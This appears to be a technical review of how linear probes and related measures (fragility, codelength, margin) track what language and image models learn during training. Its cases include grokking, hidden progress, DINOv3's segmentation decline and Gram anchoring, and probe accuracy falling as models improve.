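A related effect occurs when a network already does well on new examples like those it was trained on. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small language models on tasks that two rules could solve equally well. One task was to turn a statement into a question. For "The dog will sleep", a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, since they are the same word. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will sleep". Moving the first auxiliary verb gives "Can the dog that swim will sleep?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary verb gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can swim sleep?"

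Both rules fit the training data, but only the second works on the sentences in a separate test set. Accuracy on familiar sentence types levelled off early, while accuracy on the separate test set kept rising for many more steps. For questions, accuracy on the separate test set was below 40% when accuracy on familiar sentences had peaked. With longer training, average accuracy across ten runs reached about 80% on datasets where earlier studies, which stopped training sooner, had reported less than 20%.

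Murty and colleagues tracked three internal measures: the size of the weights, how much the model concentrates its attention on a few tokens, and how closely its processing of a sentence resembles a tree of nested phrases. None of these is a trained probe, but the tree score comes closest because, like a probe, it tests whether the representations contain a particular structure.

The tree score rose during training in all the models they examined, including those that never learned the rule based on sentence structure. It was highest in models of medium depth, which were also the most likely to learn that rule. The trees resembled the true grammar of the sentences even in models that failed the test. So an internal score that rises during a plateau may not lead to better performance later. Training data also influences whether models learn such rules, as *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) stresses.

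### Late learning in language model pretraining

Large language models see most of their training text only once, so they have little chance to memorize it all before they generalize. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for something like grokking by following individual texts through ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It counted a text as memorized once its loss fell below a small threshold and stayed close to its final value at every later checkpoint. This criterion defines a plateau more clearly than the flat look of a curve does.

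They then matched groups of memorized texts with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. Accuracy on the questions rose sharply after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. The rise was sharp partly because the researchers grouped questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly. The loss had levelled off only on the selected texts, and the model was still learning from others.

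As training went on, OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, processed different texts along more similar routes through its network. These routes tracked benchmark scores, but the researchers did not use them to train a probe. They fine-tuned each checkpoint lightly before testing it, so some of the improvement could come from how well the model responded to fine-tuning.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used a simple linear probe. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP. They divided the pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five kinds of grammar, the model reached 80% accuracy earlier on pairs with familiar phrases than on those with new ones. Random divisions of the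 same size rarely produced such a delay.

The probe's direction was the average difference between the representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the familiar pairs. The probe scored sentences from the new pairs along this direction, and it separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones better after the model had learned to handle new phrases than before.

The loss had not leveled off, since 2,000 steps cover only the very start of training. For most kinds of grammar, the model's loss on the new phrases also fell substantially during the delay. As in the constellation example, measuring the loss on the relevant text alone would have shown the improvement without a probe.

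In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), probes for repeating patterns in how language models represent numbers became more accurate smoothly from the start of pretraining, rather than jumping after a delay. The paper attributes this to a constant supply of varied text, which leaves the model without a fixed set of examples to memorize. Wu and Wei compared OLMo-3 checkpoints by training stage, not at matched loss, so the late fall in probe error on that model doesn't show that probes improve once the loss is flat.

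### Scores stuck at chance

A score can also stay at chance because partial knowledge earns no credit. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a puzzle with this property. The input is a row of, say, 50 random zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether three unknown positions contain an odd number of ones. With 50 digits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions. A network that has found two of the right positions still gets only half the answers right, because the digit in the third position changes the answer half the time.

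Many kinds of network learned to solve such puzzles. Most showed a long plateau in both loss and accuracy, then improved suddenly. No run succeeded almost immediately in a million attempts, though some should have if the networks had been searching at random. How long a network took to succeed depended mainly on its starting weights, not on which examples it saw.

The reason is that even at the start, the average correction to the weights differs slightly for the relevant positions, and these small differences build up over many steps. Barak and colleagues tracked this progress by measuring the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which grew during the plateau.

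They also proved that a simplified network must go through a plateau, with its error at 49% or more for nearly all of the time it takes to solve the puzzle. With four relevant positions, the share of time spent below 49% error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the length of the input. This is the most firmly established plateau discussed here, but they again did not measure progress with a probe. A change in the weights does not show whether a linear classifier could already identify the relevant positions from the network's representations.

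Ravulapalli and Chadha come closer to testing this in a real language model, Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. They took six-choice questions that the model got wrong and checked whether a probe on its representations picked the right answer. Over training, the number of questions that the model got wrong but the probe got right rose from 75 to 225, even though the model's error rate fell. In 147 of those 225 cases, the model gave the right answer a probability below one in six, the chance level.

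So the probe could increasingly find answers the model did not give. But the model's own score was also improving, so the benchmark was not stuck at chance. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, which could have contributed to the rise. Their saved results don't identify individual questions, so they can't show whether the model later learned to answer the ones the probe solved first.

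## What can be measured once probe accuracy reaches its own ceiling?

Probe accuracy can also stop changing while the model is still training. Once a probe gets nearly every test example right, researchers need a harder test or a finer measure to tell whether the representations are still improving. Finer measures have shown changes that accuracy did not, but one produced a trend that came mostly from activation size.

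### A probe that levels off early

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens). At each of the model's 16 layers, a linear probe used the average of a sentence's token representations to predict whether the sentence had moral content. The data were 240 sentence pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Averaged over layers, accuracy rose from 59% before training to 94% at step 4,000, but was only 95% at step 36,000.

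Probe accuracy reaches its ceiling early because of the data. A classifier given only which words a sentence contains gets 86% right, so the model has to do little more than distinguish words like "betrayed" from words like "greeted".

A harder dataset of 200 pairs keeps the verb the same and changes a milder word. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother. Reblitz-Richardson compared both datasets with one on sentiment and one on grammar:

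| What the probe detects | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which the probe passes about 70% | Accuracy once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moral word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| A positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| A grammatical error | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The probe succeeds first on the datasets that are easiest to classify from words alone. The timing may therefore reflect how easy each dataset is rather than the order in which the model learns.

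A separate test gives better evidence that the model represents moral meaning in context. The 200 pairs come in four kinds, depending on whether the motive, the target, the consequence or someone's role changes. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three kinds and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. Probe accuracy rose from 55% before the model was trained to about 82% by step 9,000, while a words-only classifier reached about 60%.

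### How much noise a probe can tolerate

Reblitz-Richardson's finer measure is fragility, which describes how easily noise in the representations defeats a probe. The researcher trains a probe on clean representations, adds random noise to the test representations, and finds the lowest noise level at which accuracy drops below 60%. This level is the critical noise:

σ* = min { σ ∈ S : A(h + ε) < 0.6 }, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I) and S = {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10}

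Here h stands for the test representations, A is the probe's accuracy, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each entry. A low critical noise means the representation is fragile. If accuracy never drops below 60%, the layer gets the maximum value of 10.

In a toy example, two layers each have a probe that is 100% accurate. In layer P, every test sentence is 2 units from the probe's decision boundary, and in layer Q every sentence is 0.5 units from it. A sentence stays on the correct side with probability Φ(distance/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives the following accuracies:

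| Noise level σ | Layer P | Layer Q | Layer Q with all activations 8 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 69% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 57% | 91% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% | 66% |
| Critical noise | 10 | 3 | 10 (the maximum) |

Critical noise distinguishes P from Q even though their probes are equally accurate. The last column shows a weakness of the measure. Multiplying every activation by eight raises the critical noise from 3 to the maximum without changing the arrangement of the sentences.

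### Larger activations look more robust

This weakness affected the results on OLMo-2. Mean critical noise for the moral-word probe fell from 10 at step 4,000 to 6.1 at step 36,000. It fell from 10 to 1.8 in the early layers and stayed at 10 in the late layers. Accuracy stayed near 95% over these steps, even though the early layers seemed to be growing steadily more fragile.

But activations in this model grow about eightfold from the early to the late layers, so the same noise disturbs an early layer much more. Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by scaling the noise to each layer's root mean square activation, the typical size of its entries. The ratio between late and early layers then fell from 7–15 to about 2, and the decline after step 4,000 largely disappeared.

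The same happened with the context-dependent dataset. Its raw critical noise had fallen from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, averaged over four random splits of the data. Using four splits made a chance result unlikely, but it could not remove an error that affected all of them.

### Equal accuracy, different fragility

Reblitz-Richardson recommends using unscaled noise only for comparisons within a layer, and concludes that these still reveal differences that accuracy misses. The main example is a fine-tuning experiment that started from the step-1,000 checkpoint and used three kinds of text:

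| Fine-tuning text | Accuracy at the best layer | Mean critical noise | Fragile layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 74% | 7.38 | 6 of 16 |
| Repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" | 75% | 5.63 | 10 of 16 |
| Writings by Darwin | 75% | 6.94 | 7 of 16 |

The loss on the repeated statements fell from 5.5 to 1.0, far more than on the other texts. The model that fitted its training text best therefore had the most fragile representations. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this fragility to the model memorizing the sentence templates, which left the probe with narrow margins.

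The difference in fragility is smaller than it looks. All three means match what we would get if every fragile layer had a critical noise of 3 and every other layer had 10. In that case, the gap between the fables and the repeated statements comes from four layers moving one step on a coarse grid, and a slight change in noise tolerance can move a layer by a step. Comparing the same layer in two models also requires its activations to be about the same size in both.

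The evidence for equal accuracy is weak too. The test set has 16 sentences for each of six moral categories, or 96 in total, so the gap between 74% and 75% is one sentence. The standard error at 75% accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so a real difference of several points could go unnoticed. The probes also had only a few hundred training sentences, and a probe with so few labels can be far from its lowest possible error, according to Wu and Wei's label law.

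The late decline in raw critical noise did not appear in a larger model either. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, mean critical noise was 5.1 at step 353,000 and about 5.3 at step 1.4 million.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) scores a probe by codelength, an older measure that accounts for how quickly the probe learns. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used Voita and Titov's version that sends the probe's weights along with the labels. Voita and Titov also propose an online code, which does not send the weights and works with ordinary probes.

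Suppose Alice has the representations and their labels, and Bob has only the representations.

1. Alice sends Bob a first batch of labels without compression.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, using the same settings, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. A label costs few bits if the probe gave it a high probability.
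4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), for i = 1 to S − 1.

K is the number of classes, S is the number of batches, and tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of batch i. The term pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first tᵢ labels assigns to the correct labels in the next batch. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the batch endpoints roughly double from 0.1% of the data to 100%.

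In an example with invented numbers, probes on two checkpoints are both 95% accurate on new examples after training on all 800 available yes-or-no labels.

| Labels sent | Early checkpoint, bits per label | Total | Late checkpoint, bits per label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.9 | 90 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 201–400 | 0.6 | 120 | 0.3 | 60 |
| 401–800 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.2 | 80 |
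| All | | 430 | | 290 |

Accuracy would not change between the checkpoints, but the codelength falls by about a third because the probe on the late checkpoint needs fewer examples to find the pattern.

Voita and Titov found smaller differences of this kind in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Part-of-speech probes were 97.5% accurate on its first layer above the word embeddings and 97.3% on its second. The codelengths were 96,000 and 115,000 bits, a difference of 20%. When they retrained the probes with other random seeds, the two layers sometimes switched order by accuracy but not by codelength.

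Codelength also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another test on ELMo's first layer, randomizing the weights above the embeddings lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but raised the codelength from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

### What codelength depends on

Codelengths are comparable only between probes with the same number of labeled examples, and even the ranking of layers can change with that number. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, computed codelengths for part-of-speech probes on ELMo. The embedding layer had the shortest code with 461 labeled examples but the longest with 474,838, when the first layer above it had the shortest.

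Whitney and colleagues suggest choosing a target loss and counting how many labels a probe needs to reach it. For a loss of 0.1 nats, a probe on the first layer needed about 238,000 labels, and a probe on the second layer needed all 474,838. A probe on the embedding layer never reached the target. This measure doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, as long as there are enough labels to reach the target.

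*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) raises the more basic objection that the theory behind codelength compares different models of the same data, while researchers who probe two networks use one type of probe on two sets of representations. But the labels are the same for both networks, so codelength still measures how easily that type of probe learns them from each set of representations.

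### Log loss and margin

Log loss, the probe's cross-entropy on the test examples, is a simpler choice that needs only one probe per checkpoint. If the probability of the correct label rises from 0.90 to 0.99 on every example, accuracy doesn't change, but log loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010 nats. A few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Log loss also depends on how the probe is fitted. When a boundary separates the training examples perfectly, a probe without a penalty on large weights can keep growing more confident for as long as it trains.

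Once accuracy reaches its ceiling, researchers can still measure margin, the distance between an example and the probe's boundary, |w · h + b| / ‖w‖. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains that accuracy shows whether a boundary separates the classes, while margin shows by how much. For a linear probe, the effect of a given level of Gaussian noise depends only on these distances and on which side of the boundary each example lies. Researchers can therefore measure margins directly instead of adding noise at a coarse grid of levels, but they still have to divide the margins by the typical size of the activations.

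Plotting probe error on a logarithmic scale, as Wu and Wei do, also makes small gains near 100% accuracy visible if the test set is large enough to measure them. On 96 sentences, a probe with 95% accuracy makes about five mistakes, too few to show a steady decline in error.

### Has the model stopped improving, or only the score?

If a probe's accuracy levels off near its maximum while a harder test of a related property is still improving, the curve is flat because the first test is too easy to show further progress. For example, the accuracy of OLMo-2's moral-word probe levelled off at step 4,000, but accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of context-dependent pairs rose until about step 9,000.

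Other experiments have the same ceiling problem. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes an intervention that had erratic effects on a chatbot's refusals because the chatbot already refused 83% to 100% of the requests. Reblitz-Richardson proposes grading test items by severity and using those where the outcome is near 50%. Probe datasets could include a similar range of difficulty.

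A flat curve can also reflect the choice of measure. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that BERT's F1 scores for coreference, question answering and inference between sentences improved little, while codelengths for all three kept shrinking.

If the score has room to rise but both it and finer measures have stopped changing, the model has probably stopped improving on that property. In the PolyPythias models, van der Wal and colleagues found that codelength settled at around step 10,000, as did most F1 scores. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the BERT result, because by that step the PolyPythias models had seen about four-fifths as much text as BERT did in its whole training run.

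OLMo-2's results on context-dependent moral meaning are harder to interpret. Probe accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pairs was 83% at step 36,000 and 85% in the final model, which had trained on nearly 30 times as much text. The model may have had little left to learn about these sentences. But averaging the token representations discards word order, which could limit any probe, and some labels are debatable, such as whether lying to protect a brother is moral. Reblitz-Richardson suggests repeating the test on larger models, where higher accuracy would mean that the smaller model was the limit rather than the probe.

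The accuracy of RoBERTa's part-of-speech probes levelled off about a fifth of the way through training, but accuracy alone can't show whether the model had stopped improving. Measuring codelength or log loss at the same checkpoints could help determine whether it had.

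## Can probe accuracy fall while the model improves?

Yes, probe accuracy can fall while the model improves. The best-documented cases come from image encoders, where a probe for one task can lose accuracy over most of a training run while a probe for another task keeps improving. Researchers have seen related changes in language models, but measured them without probes.

A fall in probe accuracy is stronger evidence that probes can miss a model's improvement if the loss, a benchmark score or fine-tuned accuracy improved over the same period. If researchers use only a second probe to measure the improvement, they have shown only that accuracy rose on one probing task and fell on another.

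### Classification improves while segmentation declines

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an image encoder with 6.7 billion parameters that Meta trained without labels. The encoder computes one vector for each patch of a picture and another that summarizes the whole picture. During the training run, the researchers trained two kinds of linear probe. One used the summary vector to classify ImageNet photographs. The other used the patch vectors for segmentation, which means marking which parts of a photograph belong to a dog, a chair or another kind of object. Segmentation is a dense task because it needs an answer for every patch or pixel.

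The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels assigned to it in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number assigned to it in at least one of them. mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels, and the probe marks 80 pixels as dog, 60 of them correctly. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU for dogs is 60/120, or 50%.

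ImageNet accuracy rose throughout the run. The segmentation score peaked after about 200,000 training steps, then fell below its early level. An encoder with 1.1 billion parameters showed a milder form of this pattern.

The two probes read different vectors, and their results diverged because the relationship between those vectors changed during training. The training loss had an image-level part, which compared summaries of different crops of a picture, and a patch-level part, which tested predictions of hidden patches. Over time, the patch vectors grew more similar to the summary vector. At 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth, compact region around it. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches elsewhere in the picture also looked similar. A patch vector that mostly describes the whole picture helps to classify the picture but is poor for locating the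 boundary between a dog and a sofa.

### Gram anchoring

Siméoni and colleagues repaired the patch vectors by adding a term to the loss, a method they call Gram anchoring. It compares the model in training with a copy from earlier in the run, when the patch vectors were still good:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S holds the current model's patch vectors for one picture, one per row, each scaled to length 1. X_G holds the earlier copy's vectors for the same picture. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives a Gram matrix, which contains the cosine similarity between every pair of patches. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two Gram matrices.

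In a toy picture with three patches, two show a cat and one shows the sky. In the earlier copy, the two cat patches have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the sky. In the current model, the similarity between the cat patches is still 0.9, but each one's similarity to the sky has risen to 0.6. Each pair appears twice in the table, so the loss is 2 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 1. Rotating all the current vectors together would not change the loss, so the model can keep changing its representations as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

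The researchers added this term only after one million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. In another version, they computed the earlier copy's vectors from pictures at twice the resolution and averaged those vectors down to the normal size, which gives smoother similarities.

| Further training | ImageNet probe accuracy | Segmentation probe (ADE20k), mIoU | Depth probe error (NYU) |
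|---|---|---|---|
| Without Gram anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3% | 0.307 |
| With Gram anchoring | 88.0% | 53.6% | 0.285 |
| With Gram anchoring at double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7% | 0.281 |

The repair lowered the ImageNet probe's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so a model can have both good patch vectors and a good summary vector. Taking the earlier copy from step 100,000 instead of 200,000 made little difference, but taking it from step one million gave worse results, evidently because the model had by then lost something it had earlier in training.

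### The same decline in sixteen training methods

Siméoni and colleagues report the problem in long training runs of encoders with more than about 300 million parameters. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found it in much smaller encoders. They trained linear segmentation probes on checkpoints from sixteen methods for training encoders without labels, using four labelled image datasets. With every method, segmentation was worse at the end of training than at its best, though the gap was sometimes tiny. In the examples they plot, the training loss converged and classification kept improving as segmentation declined.

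Probe accuracy might fall because the model adapts too closely to its training images and does worse on others. To test this, Dai and colleagues trained an encoder on the COCO image collection with DINO, an earlier method that DINOv3's builds on, then probed it on the same collection. The final checkpoint still scored 4.0 mIoU points below the best one, so a mismatch between training and test images can't be the whole cause.

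They also analysed which representations work well for a simple classifier that assigns each patch to the class with the nearest centre. This classifier makes few mistakes when classes are far apart compared with their spread. Suppose two class centres are 4 units apart and each class has a radius of 1, so the margin, the distance minus the radius, is 3. If training shrinks the distance to 3 and the radius to 0.9, the classes are tighter but the margin falls to 2.1. Classes that differ along many directions are also easier to keep apart.

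Dai and colleagues trace the decline to the loss of one or both of these properties. In an encoder trained with MoCo v3, the patch vectors collapsed onto a few directions. In the DINO encoder, the distances between classes shrank faster than the classes themselves, as in the example.

### Choosing an earlier checkpoint

Developers could avoid the damage by keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one, but finding it with probes takes labelled pictures and a new probe for each checkpoint. Dai and colleagues propose an estimate that needs no labels, the Dense representation Structure Estimator:

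DSE = M_inter − M_intra + λ · M_dim

Since the true classes are unknown, an algorithm first sorts the patch vectors into clusters, which stand in for classes. M_inter is the average distance from a vector to the nearest centre of another cluster, and M_intra is the average radius of the clusters. M_dim is the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the vectors effectively span. The constant λ puts M_dim on the same scale as the other two terms.

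The estimate ranked checkpoints fairly well. Its average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with segmentation scores was 0.57, so it put about 78% of checkpoint pairs in the right order. For DINO, however, the correlation was not statistically significant on three of the four collections, and it was 0.00 on one of these, COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with added labels. This weakens the explanation for DINO's decline, which is based on the same quantities.

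Choosing checkpoints with the estimate raised mIoU by an average of 3.0 points compared with using the final checkpoint. Choosing with labels raised it by 3.6 points, and choosing by training loss lowered it by 1.0. Results differed greatly between methods, six of which appear below.

| Training method | COCO-Stuff | PASCAL VOC | ADE20k | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | +15.8 | +36.1 | +12.1 | +9.9 |
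| BYOL | +6.4 | +5.7 | +7.8 | +7.3 |
| DINO | +4.1 | +10.5 | +3.5 | 0.0 |
| iBOT | +2.2 | +2.4 | +3.4 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| SwAV | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 | 0.0 |

MoCo v3 accounts for almost 40% of the total gain. Its final checkpoint scored 5.9% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 42.0% for the chosen checkpoint. Without MoCo v3, the average gain is 2.0 points, and 28 of the 64 results improved by half a point or less. So the decline is common, but for many methods it is too small to matter much.

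### Classification probes can fall too

Tasks other than dense ones are also affected. In *SLIP*, Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021) combined CLIP's training on captioned pictures with a second task that needs only the pictures. They trained three sizes of encoder on 15 million captioned photographs for 25, 50 or 100 passes through the data. The results below are ImageNet accuracies for the largest encoder, which has 307 million parameters.

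| Passes through the data | Linear probe | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.0% | 46.2% | 84.2% |
| 50 | 75.8% | 47.4% | 84.7% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 47.9% | 84.8% |

Probe accuracy fell while zero-shot and fine-tuned accuracy both rose. This is stronger evidence than the DINOv3 result that probe accuracy can fall as a model improves, because neither of the other two measures comes from a probe on frozen representations. The drop is only 0.9 points, but it also appears in the average over 26 datasets, which was 0.5 points lower after 100 passes than after 25. Mu and colleagues conclude that simple overfitting can't explain the drop, since the representations improved by the other two measures.

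The three rows are separate training runs, each with its own schedule, so they show the effect of planning a longer run rather than how accuracy changes during a single run. In the two smaller encoders, with 22 and 86 million parameters, probe accuracy rose with longer training. From those two alone, probe accuracy would have seemed to track the other measures well.

In *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) fitted two kinds of linear probe at three points within single training runs. They trained small encoders with I-JEPA, in which a model sees part of a picture and predicts the representations of the hidden patches. The hidden patches ranged from a random scatter to one large block. One kind of probe classified pictures into 100 classes, and the other predicted the colours within each patch. The colour probe's score is in decibels, where a drop of 3 means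 about twice the squared error.

| Hidden patches | Classification at epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 300 | Colour score at epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.8% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| Four blocks | 58.9% | 64.8% | 64.3% | 20.8 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| Two blocks | 62.2% | 66.7% | 65.3% | 21.0 | 18.8 | 18.2 |
| One block | 61.5% | 65.3% | 62.9% | 20.1 | 18.3 | 17.7 |

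With blocks, classification improved between epochs 100 and 200 while the colour probe got worse. The encoder was replacing colour details with information about what the picture shows. A developer who judged the encoder by the colour probe would have stopped training far too early.

Classification accuracy also fell between epochs 200 and 300, by 2.4 points with one block and 0.5 points with four. The first drop is unlikely to be noise, because the two one-block runs finished within 0.1 points of each other, but the second is within the variation between runs. These are all probe results, so they don't show whether the encoder was improving in some other way during those last 100 epochs. The training loss wouldn't show this either, because its targets come from a moving average of the encoder and change throughout the run.

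### Small language models late in training

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) is the closest parallel for language models. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final representation by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Xu's metric tests whether the distances between a layer's representations line up more with the directions this matrix uses than with random directions.

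In small Pythia models, whose representations have at most 1,024 entries, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training even as the loss kept improving. Models with at least 2,048 entries kept it. Xu found that a few dominant directions in the small models had moved away from the directions the unembedding uses. Removing these dominant directions restored the alignment, so they had been hiding useful structure that was still there.

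Xu compared distances and did not train a classifier, so this result does not show a fall in probe accuracy. A linear probe can give the dominant directions little weight, so it might perform as well as before. Xu's later paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), gives another reason for caution about distances. Suppose "cup" and "glass" are both likely next words. Raising both scores equally keeps their order the same, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can reverse it. In ten language models, Xu altered the final representation along the directions that move the scores least. Compared with random changes of the same length, these changes moved the scores less but changed the predictions several times as much. A measure based on distance can therefore miss changes that matter for prediction.

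Some small models get worse at prediction late in training. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters rose towards the end of the run. For the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at the best checkpoint to 73.4% at the last. In models with 160 million parameters or fewer, the final-layer representations also abruptly became more similar to one another at about the same time.

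A drop in probe accuracy on these models during this period would correctly track model quality. Xu's finding that alignment fell while the loss improved can still be true of these models if alignment started to fall before the loss began to rise.

Godey and colleagues suggest that the short representation vectors of small models limit their predictions. A model computes the scores for all tokens from one vector, so if that vector has 512 entries, the scores can vary in at most 512 independent ways. When Godey and colleagues attached new output matrices to frozen models, predictions became noticeably worse once the matrix was limited to fewer than about 1,000 directions, regardless of model size.

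This limit does not make a late decline inevitable. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter model with the same configuration as the smallest Pythia, except for the order of two operations in each layer. Its loss did not rise late in training. Neither did the loss of another version, trained on less text in smaller batches, even though its unembedding used far fewer directions. Across 108 small models, they found measures of this kind mostly reflected training choices such as batch size and could not reliably predict performance.

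Neither Godey et al. nor Kulkarni et al. trained probes on labelled examples. PolyPythias did probe models of this size, but benchmark accuracy also fell late in training in all but the largest, so it isn't a clear case of a probe getting worse as the model improves. The evidence that probe accuracy can fall while a language model's loss improves is still much weaker than the evidence from image models.

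### Better training losses, worse probes

Probe accuracy can also fall when developers improve the training method. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the image network ResNet-50 to classify ImageNet photographs with nine loss functions, eight times each. They then trained linear probes on the last layer before the output, using eight other image datasets.

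The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy (77.0%) but the highest probe accuracy on most of the other datasets. Cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy to 77.9%, but its probe accuracy for recognizing car models was 36.7%, compared with 60.3% for the standard loss. After fine-tuning, both networks recognized car models with 91.3% accuracy.

Kornblith and colleagues explain the difference by class separation:

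R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

Distance here is 1 minus cosine similarity. If the average distance is 0.4 between two pictures of the same class and 0.6 between any two pictures, R² is 0.33. If training shrinks the first distance to 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged, R² rises to 0.67. Pulling all sports cars together helps a network label them "sports car", but it also removes the differences a probe needs to tell one model of sports car from another.

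The temperature in cosine softmax controls how far the network pulls the classes apart. The loss divides each cosine similarity by the temperature before turning it into a probability. If there are two classes and the correct one's similarity is 0.1 higher, a temperature of 0.01 gives the correct class a probability of σ(10), or almost 1, so the loss can barely fall further. A temperature of 0.08 gives σ(1.25), or 0.78, so the network can still lower its loss by pulling the classes further apart.

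| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Probe for cars | Probe for flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.24 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.56 | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.69 | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

From 0.04 upward, ImageNet accuracy hardly changes, but car probe accuracy falls by almost 20 points. Networks that are about equally accurate on the task they were trained for can therefore have very different probe accuracies. However, these networks were trained separately, so the table does not show how probe accuracy changes during a single training run.

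The effect reverses when the probe's classes match those used in training. Kornblith and colleagues replaced each network's output layer with a new ImageNet classifier trained on 40,000 images, and the networks with greater class separation did better.

In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, a stronger weight penalty on the output layer raised ImageNet accuracy to 77.7% but lowered the car probe's accuracy to 50.3%. A stronger penalty instead improved probe accuracy in the larger image models of Abnar and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues. Kornblith and colleagues suspect that this happened because the probes' classes also appeared in the larger models' pretraining data, but they did not test this.

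### Training improves what its loss measures

A common cause behind many of these cases is that training lowers a particular loss, and a probe's task may depend on information that does little to lower it. Xie and Alanwar give a precise version of this argument for I-JEPA. Let x be the visible part of a picture, f(x) the encoder's representation of it, and t the target that the model has to predict. With squared error and the best possible predictor, the loss is the average variance of t that remains once f(x) is known:

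E[Var(t | f(x))] ≥ E[Var(t | x)]

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains even given the whole visible part. The two sides are equal when f(x) keeps everything in x that helps predict the average value of t. f(x) can drop any other information without raising the loss, and this may be what happened to the details of colour.

The researchers tested whether the target determines what the encoder learns. In ordinary training, hiding four blocks made a classification probe 19.1 points more accurate than hiding random patches did. When they replaced the moving target with a fixed one from a finished encoder, the gap shrank to 1.5 points. Gram anchoring provides similar evidence, because segmentation recovered soon after researchers added this term for similarity between patches.

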